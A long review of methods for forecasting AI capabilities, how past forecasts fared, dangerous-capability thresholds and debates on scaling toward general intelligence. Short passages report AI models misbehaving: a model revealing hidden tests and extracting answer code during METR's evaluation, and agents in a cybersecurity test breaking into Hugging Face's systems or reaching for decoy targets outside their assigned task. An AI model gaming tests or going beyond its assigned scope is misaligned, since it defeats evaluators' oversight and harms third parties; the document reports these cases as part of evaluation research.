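A developer can look for rare successes by sampling many answers to each problem. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2024) did this by sampling until the model succeeded. A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem needs 1,000 attempts on average to solve it once. At one in a million, the test may cost more than the developer can afford.

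Krajewski and colleagues worked out how the chance of at least one success depends on the number of attempts k:

ln(−ln Q) = a₀ + a₁ ln C + a₂ ln k + a₃ × ln C × ln k

The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts grow with model size, as it did on HumanEval. When the team extended the formula to more compute and more than 32 attempts, its predictions were off from held-out results by 2.8 points on average.

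A small model that fails a task may begin to succeed after fine-tuning on similar problems, so developers can see the rise in accuracy at a smaller scale. Van Adrichem and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on different amounts of task data and fitted a law that included the amount as a variable. Setting the amount to zero gives a forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

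Patel and colleagues show the model an expert's solution, rather than asking it to solve the problem, and measure how well it predicts each token. A language model can give a high probability to a step it would not have found alone. The researchers produced 80 measures this way, giving more weight to certain tokens, such as rare ones or those where the model is unsure. A combination of these measures ranked the 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks that the researchers had not used to choose the combination. In a separate test, the measures predicted accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods.

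### Hinted scaling laws

Van Adrichem and colleagues make a benchmark easier by giving the model part of the solution. They measure how accuracy changes with model size and the amount of help, then use the combined trend to predict how a larger model will do without help.

They tried three kinds of hint. One shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden. For the third, a stronger model that has already seen the solution acts as a teacher and influences each token the smaller model writes. With H as the amount of help and C as training compute, their law is:

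accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

F is the near-zero score of models that are too small, and B and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. The three β values set where accuracy rises and how much compute or help that rise takes. For example, if β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 6, raising H by 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^1.5, or about 32. A developer fits the law to small models at many levels of help, then sets H to zero and enters the large model's compute.

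The researchers tested this on Delphi, a public scaling ladder with models from 447 million to 25 billion parameters. Without help, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. When the models could see half the words of the solution, all those trained with more than about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%, which gave the researchers a trend to fit.

With the teacher, a law fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations predicted a score within 3 points of the 25.9% that a model trained with 10²³ operations actually achieved. A standard law fitted to the same models' scores without hints was 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations reduced the error only to 12 points.

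Across Delphi and several families of finished models, hints reduced the median error from 21 to 4.3 points on GSM8K, the AIME mathematics exam and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The standard method sometimes made very large errors. From two small Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score near 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%. The average forecast from the two kinds of hint that don't need a teacher was off by 3 points.

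The forecast depends on having several training runs at each size. The teacher method's average error was 10.2 points with only Delphi's original runs, mostly one per size, and 3.3 points when the researchers added more. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that chance can greatly affect when a model acquires an ability.

The other two hints were less accurate on Delphi when used alone. Hiding words gave forecasts that were too low, and showing the beginning of the solution gave forecasts that were too high. Averaging the two forecasts was much more accurate, but their errors may not cancel on another test. The teacher method needs a stronger model that divides text into the same tokens, and it gave poor forecasts when the teacher came from the same family as the model being forecast.

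The results are impressive for such a large extrapolation, but they are retrospective, because the researchers chose the form of the law after studying how accuracy changed across whole model families, including the largest models. Publishing a forecast before anyone trains the large model would be a more convincing test.

### Forecasts from public models

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models of increasing size, but they can use published scores from thousands of existing models. Patel and colleagues describe an early method by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that estimates an underlying measure of capability from public benchmark scores. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so one measure can represent many tests and help compare models from different families.

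Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. They collected results for about 7,000 models and fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of them should fall below at each level of compute:

attainable score = y₀ + M × σ(a + β log₁₀ C)

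The curve starts at y₀ and rises by at most M, while a and β set where and how steeply it rises. For 10²⁴ operations, it gives scores of 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

The team fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. If the curve still held, about 98% of the newer models would fall below it. On four of six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, more newer models than expected scored above the curve, because improved methods produced better results with the same compute.

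The curve was off by only 2.2 points on average, but even a fixed limit that ignored compute was off by only 3.6. The team also tested the newer models only within the range of compute that the older ones had covered. The results therefore show how accurately the method estimates what models can achieve within that range, but not whether it works for much larger models.

A forecast based on pretraining alone may be right about the pretrained model but much too low for the version that people use. Newly pretrained models scored close to the limit for their compute on knowledge tests, but far below it in mathematics and following instructions, where post-training could still raise scores a lot.

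### Forecasts during a training run

Some methods use early results from the large run itself. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on 9,504 score histories from 144 training runs and 66 tasks. NeuNeu predicts a model's scores for the rest of a run from that model's scores in the first 20% of training and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens.

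NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. The researchers gave the standard method an advantage by supplying the true future loss. NeuNeu also estimates a range for later scores, and the range that should have contained 80% of them contained 77.6%.

Much of the improvement seems to come from using the model's earlier scores. On ARC-Challenge, the standard curve missed by 3.2 points, compared with 1.6 for a version of NeuNeu that used only past scores and 1.4 for the full version. Relying on earlier scores also limits NeuNeu, since a developer must complete a fifth of the training run before getting a forecast.

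In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) looked for early signs of an ability inside the network. The test case was continuing a repeated sequence using an induction head that depends on a unit in an early layer. Howe measured how strongly this unit had formed and used that to predict when the full ability would appear.

In 30 training runs of a two-layer transformer, the warning came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the loss also put the runs in almost the right order, but it gave only 50 steps' notice. The ability always appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a constant guess of step 6,500 would have been off by at most 900 steps. Howe's forecasts were much more precise, with a window of 300 steps. In two later tests with new settings, for which Howe fixed the rule beforehand, the ability appeared within this window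 in 19 of 20 runs.

The warning could also be false. Howe built an artificial language in which the early unit was useful for another purpose, then prevented ten models from learning the full ability. The original rule gave a false alarm for all ten, but requiring a second sign, in the model's behavior, removed them. Halving the learning rate or the batch size also more than doubled the time between the warning and the ability. Howe then found that the ability usually appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the warning, and this revised rule worked in all five runs of a further test.

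This is a single-author preprint on small models, and, like Nanda and colleagues' work on grokking, it depends on already knowing the mechanism behind the ability.

### Range, error and requirements

The errors in the table come from different models and tests, so a smaller number doesn't always mean a better method.

| Method | Range of the forecast | Error | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
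| Compute to loss to accuracy | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 4.4 to 4.7 points on average | A scaling ladder and a loss closely related to the test |
| Direct accuracy law | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 points in the same comparison, 2.0 over twelve benchmarks | A scaling ladder with scores clearly above guessing |
| Hinted law with a teacher | 1,000 times the compute | Under 3 points for one model | Worked solutions, several runs per size and a stronger model with the same tokenizer |
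| Predicting an expert's solution | 18 times the compute, within a run | About half that of other methods | Expert solutions and early checkpoints |
| Limits from public models | Newer models with similar compute | Share below the limit within 2 points of the target on four of six benchmarks | Thousands of scored models with known compute |
| NeuNeu | Last 80% of a run | 2.0 points on average | Many earlier runs and the first 20% of the new one |
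| Internal warning sign | About 1,000 training steps | 300-step window correct in 19 of 20 runs | A known mechanism for the ability |

The direct law is accurate over a much smaller increase in compute than the hundredfold jumps between earlier GPT generations. The hinted law covers a larger increase, but its best result is for a single model on grade-school mathematics, which leading models mastered long ago.

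Harder tests will also be more difficult to use for forecasting. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at a cyberattack exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so collecting thousands of attempts would be very expensive. They suggest replaying part of a successful attempt as a hint, but haven't tried it. This wouldn't work for problems that no one has solved, because there would be no successful attempt to replay.

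A more basic limit of all these methods is that somebody must already have identified the ability and found a way to test for it. Even Howe's warning sign needed a test of repeated sequences to establish when the ability appeared. A scaling law for fantasy role-playing would not have revealed the other uses that AI Dungeon's players found for GPT-3.

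## How forecasts of real models turned out

Researchers have tested most forecasting methods on existing models. Publishing a dated forecast before anyone has built the model is harder.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, launched a contest in which professional forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the results. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score rose from 6.9% to 50.3%, while the forecasters had expected 12.7%. On the MMLU exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the result was 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both tests. But they slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would handle pictures altered to fool them.

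Timing made the MATH forecast look worse. The 50.3% came from a model called Minerva, whose makers published it on the very day the forecasts were for. If they had published it a day later, the best score that day would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too high. But timing doesn't fully excuse the forecasters. Steinhardt had also paid a group with a good record to forecast the MATH score for 2026, and 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

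A year later, Steinhardt's own forecasts did better. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had listed likely sources of improvement in advance, and most of them came about, though he forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data.

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used scaling trends to predict the performance of models with ten times the compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score on a collection of hard tasks and about 18 points for individual tasks.

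### Benchmark forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people about the year ahead. Most had worked in AI for only a few years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the year's best scores.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
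|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, although some of the rise was already known. OpenAI's o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath, and the AI Digest added those figures to the survey a few weeks after it opened.

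The largest error was on Cybench. Some forecasters judged the benchmark by how hard it seemed instead of extending its existing trend. Many also expected developers to avoid reporting high scores because these would attract scrutiny. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, possibly because of faults in the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

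The survey's median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. One event can't show that 30% was the wrong probability. Forecasters could extrapolate from past scores on FrontierMath, but they had no comparable record of how much models help with biological weapons.

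Experts did worse on a programming benchmark. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030.

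That result is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, according to a reader's comment below the article. The leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each and three in total. The panel's forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems.

### Forecasts of time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's best-known chart tracks this for software tasks.

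On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, but she chose a higher figure because recent progress might have been faster. Less than two months later, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after the five-hour model, had already reached about 12 hours.

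The measurement was too imprecise to show how far off she was. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the best models solved nearly all the tasks it had. Some models also cheated. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes used its submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

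Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience with cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon for tasks that models complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models it covered, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

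The February estimate had looked solid because leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. A trend can therefore fit past models closely even when the next ones will depart from it. AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's six longest tasks every time.

### AI 2027 and work inside the companies

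Other forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. For example, the forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score by mid-2025 was 85%, but the actual best was 74.5%.

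The grade depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the 15 were about compute, so the project preferred to average by category. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the project's forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the project had published, which contained an error.

One measure that was behind schedule later caught up. The scenario predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a similar speedup at Anthropic, though METR measured rising benchmark scores, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a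 speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. He also argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. Using company data, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

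Some of that gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the particular area might be up to ten times faster. Even after accounting for that, a factor of three or four would remain. A forecast can therefore be accurate about a benchmark and still mislead readers about how much research AI can do.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task needed judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

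Forecasts about open-ended achievements can also be hard to score. Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a leading mathematics journal in 2026. By the summer she thought this was clearly wrong, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

### Why an index is easier to forecast than an ability

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been steadier than any of these measures. At the start of 2026, the best score was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the record had been rising by about 15.5 points a year. Extending that trend from the model's release in November 2025 gives about 166 for September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167.

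Epoch AI found that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast from early 2024 would have been too low. The index covers public models, and thezvi points out that Anthropic's acceleration is much clearer when the chart includes the company's unreleased models.

By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the index. At 15.5 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months, which agrees with METR's recent trend. The two measures may therefore reflect much the same progress, but a five-point error that looks small on the index doubles or halves the forecast horizon.

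An average over many tasks is easier to predict than a single task's score because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks were each off by 18 points, independently of one another, the forecast for their average would typically be off by less than 4. The errors cancel less when something such as a new training method affects all the tasks at once.

The index treats the score on each benchmark as an S-shaped curve:

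expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's position on the index, D is the difficulty of the benchmark on the same scale, and s sets how quickly scores rise. Researchers can estimate D from models' scores only once models begin to solve the benchmark, so they can't estimate it for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown.

If experts can place the difficulty of a certain cyberattack only to within ten points on the index, they can predict when AI will be able to carry it out only to within about eight months, even if the index rises exactly as forecast. Ganguli and colleagues' comparison with weather forecasts applies here. AISI likewise cautions that its trend does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

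### Three sources of surprise

A forecaster may get the trend wrong, as AISI and Cotra did. This is the easiest mistake to correct, because each new model provides another data point. AISI nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time within three months.

An ability may also surprise developers because nobody tested for it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether the model Astra could exploit 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A model can also use a known skill in an unexpected way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56%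 of trials, while Astra never did.

Finally, a model may have an ability that the test doesn't reveal. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates their abilities. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks under the limit but solved it on every attempt when there was no limit. In simulated attacks on company networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably have kept improving with more.

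Tools can also raise a model's score. A reader of Steinhardt's second report noted that GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH when it could run code, well above the 69.6% record that had settled the forecast. The contest's rules excluded such tools, but they wouldn't limit someone misusing a model. More data on past scores can correct a mistaken estimate of the trend, but it does not reveal abilities that the tests missed or restricted.

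### How developers judge whether a model is dangerous

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

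On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

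"Cannot rule out" is a deliberately low standard of proof. OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence because a developer that waited for a full demonstration could miss an ability its tests did not reveal. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. In expert-led assessments, the model had taken control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full administrator access to an operating system.

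The warning still came after the model existed. OpenAI paused some internal work, which must have been running under weaker controls until then. Neither of its two posts includes a forecast of Astra's cyber abilities made before training. OpenAI published its forecast for GPT-4, but that covered ordinary programming problems. It has sometimes warned of a threshold in advance, as in June 2025, when it set out new safeguards because its models were approaching the High level in biology.

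Anthropic's threshold for AI's effect on its own research is a speedup that fits two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached this threshold. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days and five tasks for its own capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5. After METR's longer investigation, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, but the low end of METR's estimate, a 1.3-times speedup, would put the company well short of it.

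## Whether scaling one architecture can produce general intelligence

The most ambitious claim about scaling is that the transformer, or something close to it, will reach general intelligence if developers keep adding compute. An accurate forecast for the next model doesn't establish this, because it doesn't show where the trend ends. Leading developers still use the transformer but no longer rely on scaling pretraining alone, so evidence that pretraining alone will fall short doesn't rule out reaching general intelligence with a transformer.

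### The case for scale

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known argument for scaling in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over decades of AI research, general methods able to use more and more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, relied on a fairly simple search running on a lot of special hardware, while other researchers had tried to build in a grandmaster's understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on many recordings beat hand-written rules about language, and neural networks later beat the statistical models. Sutton argued that building in knowledge usually helped at first, but that progress then levelled off while computation kept getting cheaper.

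Sutton recommended search and learning without recommending a particular architecture. The transformer fits his pattern because developers could train it with far more compute than recurrent networks. But the same pattern suggests that something else will eventually replace it, just as the statistical speech models were replaced. His examples also come from fields where success was easy to score, and they don't show how much compute general intelligence would take.

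In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written soon after GPT-3 appeared, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen describes a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. In the strong form, once researchers have an architecture that scales well, they can simply train larger networks on varied data, and sophisticated behavior will follow because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data at once. In the weak form, intelligence needs many separate algorithms, and compute is mainly a tool for finding them, so somebody still has to invent each one.

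The strong form depends on the order in which a model learns. In his 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern explained that a model has to memorise an enormous number of facts before reasoning becomes worth learning, because reasoning only rarely helps it predict the next token. This is a good reason not to dismiss a method because its small models can't reason. But if the most valuable abilities come last, developers can get them only at the most expensive stage of scaling.

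Gwern had thought that simpler networks without attention might catch up with transformers, because differences between architectures seemed to disappear at scale. In notes he added to his predictions in 2025, he wrote that these networks were surprisingly competitive in research but still distinctly inferior, and that nobody used them in practice. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that transformers and older recurrent networks improve at different rates as compute grows. The choice of architecture still matters at scale, so the transformer might not be the best architecture.

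Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" is a list of seven factors, none of which is an architecture. The list came two years before Sutton's essay, according to Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of Amodei's February 2026 interview. He believes that each tenfold increase in RL compute brings a similar gain, not only in mathematics contests but across a broad range of tasks. Patel summarised Amodei's view as saying that a "country of geniuses in a data center" is just a few years away.

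A steady trend across a company's models is weaker evidence than it seems that scaling one architecture can produce general intelligence. Khatri and colleagues found that scores under a fixed reinforcement learning recipe approach a ceiling as compute increases, and that changing the recipe can raise that ceiling. If Anthropic improved its recipe with each model, a straight-line trend in its results would reflect those improvements as well as the added compute.

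### Why Sutton doubts language models

Sutton himself doesn't think language models are the way forward. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but said they also put in a lot of human knowledge, which his essay warned against. A language model learns what a person would probably write next, but it doesn't act in the world and find out whether it predicted the consequences correctly. Sutton wants systems that learn continually from their own experience, and he expects them to overtake language models.

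Go illustrates Sutton's point. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero became stronger by playing only against itself. However, AlphaGo had already beaten one of the world's best players in 2016, despite starting from human games. Sutton could therefore be right that a better method will eventually win, and language models could still reach human level before then.

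Reinforcement learning also supplies some of what he says is missing, because a model learns from consequences when a program it writes fails. But this happens mostly during training, and only on tasks the developer has chosen and can grade.

### LeCun on errors and world models

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that models which write one token at a time are doomed. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then:

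P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose a model averages one error per 1,000-token answer. If the errors fall at random, about 37% of the answers have none. If they are concentrated in a tenth of the answers, with ten in each, 90% have none. Errors probably cluster to some extent, because most tokens are easy and a few decisions are hard.

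A more important assumption is that the model never recovers. Suppose a model that has gone wrong has a probability r of getting back on course at each token. The chance that it is on course after n tokens becomes:

P(on course) = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)^n

This is LeCun's formula when r is zero. Otherwise, as the answer gets longer, the last term shrinks towards zero and the probability approaches r/(r + e). The table uses an error rate of 0.1% per token.

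| Length of answer | No recovery | 1% chance of recovery per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | 91% |

Reasoning models count against the version without recovery, since o1 learned to correct its own mistakes and did better with more time to think.

LeCun's argument still partly holds when a model doesn't notice its mistake or can't undo it. An agent that has sent a confidential file to the wrong person can't take it back by reasoning further. Agents do fail more often on longer tasks. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord found that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. Under this pattern, halving the failure rate doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time. So every model's success rate can fall exponentially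 with task length, even as each new model completes longer tasks than the last.

LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns about how objects move and what actions cause. He has estimated in lectures that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with two million optic nerve fibres that each carry roughly one byte a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, or as much as all the text used to train a very large language model. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and lets the system compare possible actions before it chooses one.

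LeCun's proposed design predicts a summary of the next scene instead of every detail. In a video of a car on a tree-lined road, for example, it is meant to predict the car's path but not the movement of each leaf. Meta tested this approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data.

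That is good evidence that the approach works for simple physical tasks, but it is not good evidence that language models can't form world models. OthelloGPT learned to represent a game board from lists of moves alone, although researchers disagree about how coherent that representation is. People blind from birth also become generally intelligent, though they still learn about the world through touch and movement. Whether a system counts as AGI also depends on the definition. A system that can do only non-physical work could meet Shah and colleagues' standard but fail one that requires cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

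### Reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that making neural networks larger will not make them reliable enough, and that AI needs other components alongside deep learning. He writes in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that he has said in his newsletter from the start that scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't". By most definitions he is right that it hasn't, but this would also be true if scaling were three years from succeeding.

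The models' uneven abilities are better evidence. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that a leading model reads analog clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. A person who could do the mathematics could almost certainly tell the time, so an employer can't infer a model's skill at one task from its skill at another the way they could with a person.

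How much scale helps depends heavily on the task. If errors fell only as fast as the reducible loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula, cutting them tenfold would take about three million times the compute. But GPT-3's loss per digit in three-digit addition fell about 11-fold when the model grew 13-fold. Some errors disappear quickly with size, but removing others by scale alone might take too much compute. Gwern, who is much more optimistic than Marcus, also thought in 2022 that the extreme reliability self-driving cars need would hold them back.

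Developers now partly address the problem by letting models run code, search for documents and check proofs with other programs. Marcus can reasonably call this the kind of combined system he asked for. Defenders of scaling can reply that the model learned when to use the tools and that the transformer inside it is unchanged. Both descriptions are accurate.

### Sutskever on generalisation

Sutskever's doubts differ because he expects the current methods to keep improving. He told Patel that the fundamental problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

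Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble an extreme version of the first, because companies collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. This would explain how a model can excel at contests but make poor decisions in an ordinary software project.

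The comparison may be unfair, because evolution prepared people to learn. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. He argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People learn these subjects well too, so he concludes that they have a better way of learning.

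This doesn't quite follow, since a programmer may rely on much older abilities, such as planning and keeping track of objects. Sutskever also mentions that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from scale.

Sutskever's and LeCun's complaints partly conflict. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data, while LeCun says that a four-year-old has taken in about as much. They differ mostly because LeCun counts what the child sees. If his way of counting is right, people may learn from different data rather than less data, and training on video might close some of the gap between models and people without a better learning method.

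Sutskever said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, though he does not claim to have shown that scale can't fix the problem. He has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody outside his company can test them. He argued that finding such a principle need not take the largest computers. AlexNet, the image network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after others had confirmed its value with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed, but thinks his company has enough compute to convince people.

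Companies can also make up for poor generalisation by paying for more practice. Even if a model needs a thousand times as many exercises as a person to learn bookkeeping, the developer pays for them once and can then sell the skill to millions of customers. This approach doesn't work for knowledge that only one employer needs, such as how a particular hospital schedules its operating rooms.

### Learning after deployment

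People learn that kind of thing on the job. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so what it learns from a customer on Monday is gone on Tuesday unless other software saves it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for the ability to retain what it learns.

Sutskever thinks continual learning matters so much that it should change the definition of the goal. He told Patel that a human being would not qualify as AGI in the usual sense of a finished system that can do everything, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He imagines a superintelligence that is released more like a brilliant 15-year-old, who knows little at first and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

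Patel pressed Amodei on the same point, using the example of video editors who become valuable by learning what their employer likes. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, Amodei answered that in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its current input without changing its parameters, will lie somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. He also granted that how differently people and models learn is a puzzle, but thought the puzzle probably didn't matter.

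In-context learning becomes difficult when a job involves more information than a model can hold in its context. An employee who reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day takes in roughly six million words in six months, or about eight million tokens. A model that can hold a million tokens would have to work from summaries of most of that, which would keep only what seemed important at the time. A good editor's sense of what a client will reject may come from hundreds of small reactions that no one thought to write down.

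The commentary adds a practical reason why companies focus on more RL and more data instead of learning on the fly. More RL and data clearly work, while learning on the fly does not work yet, and what a model learned this way could be lost when a new model replaces it a couple of months later. Changes to the parameters might not carry over to the new model, though saved notes would.

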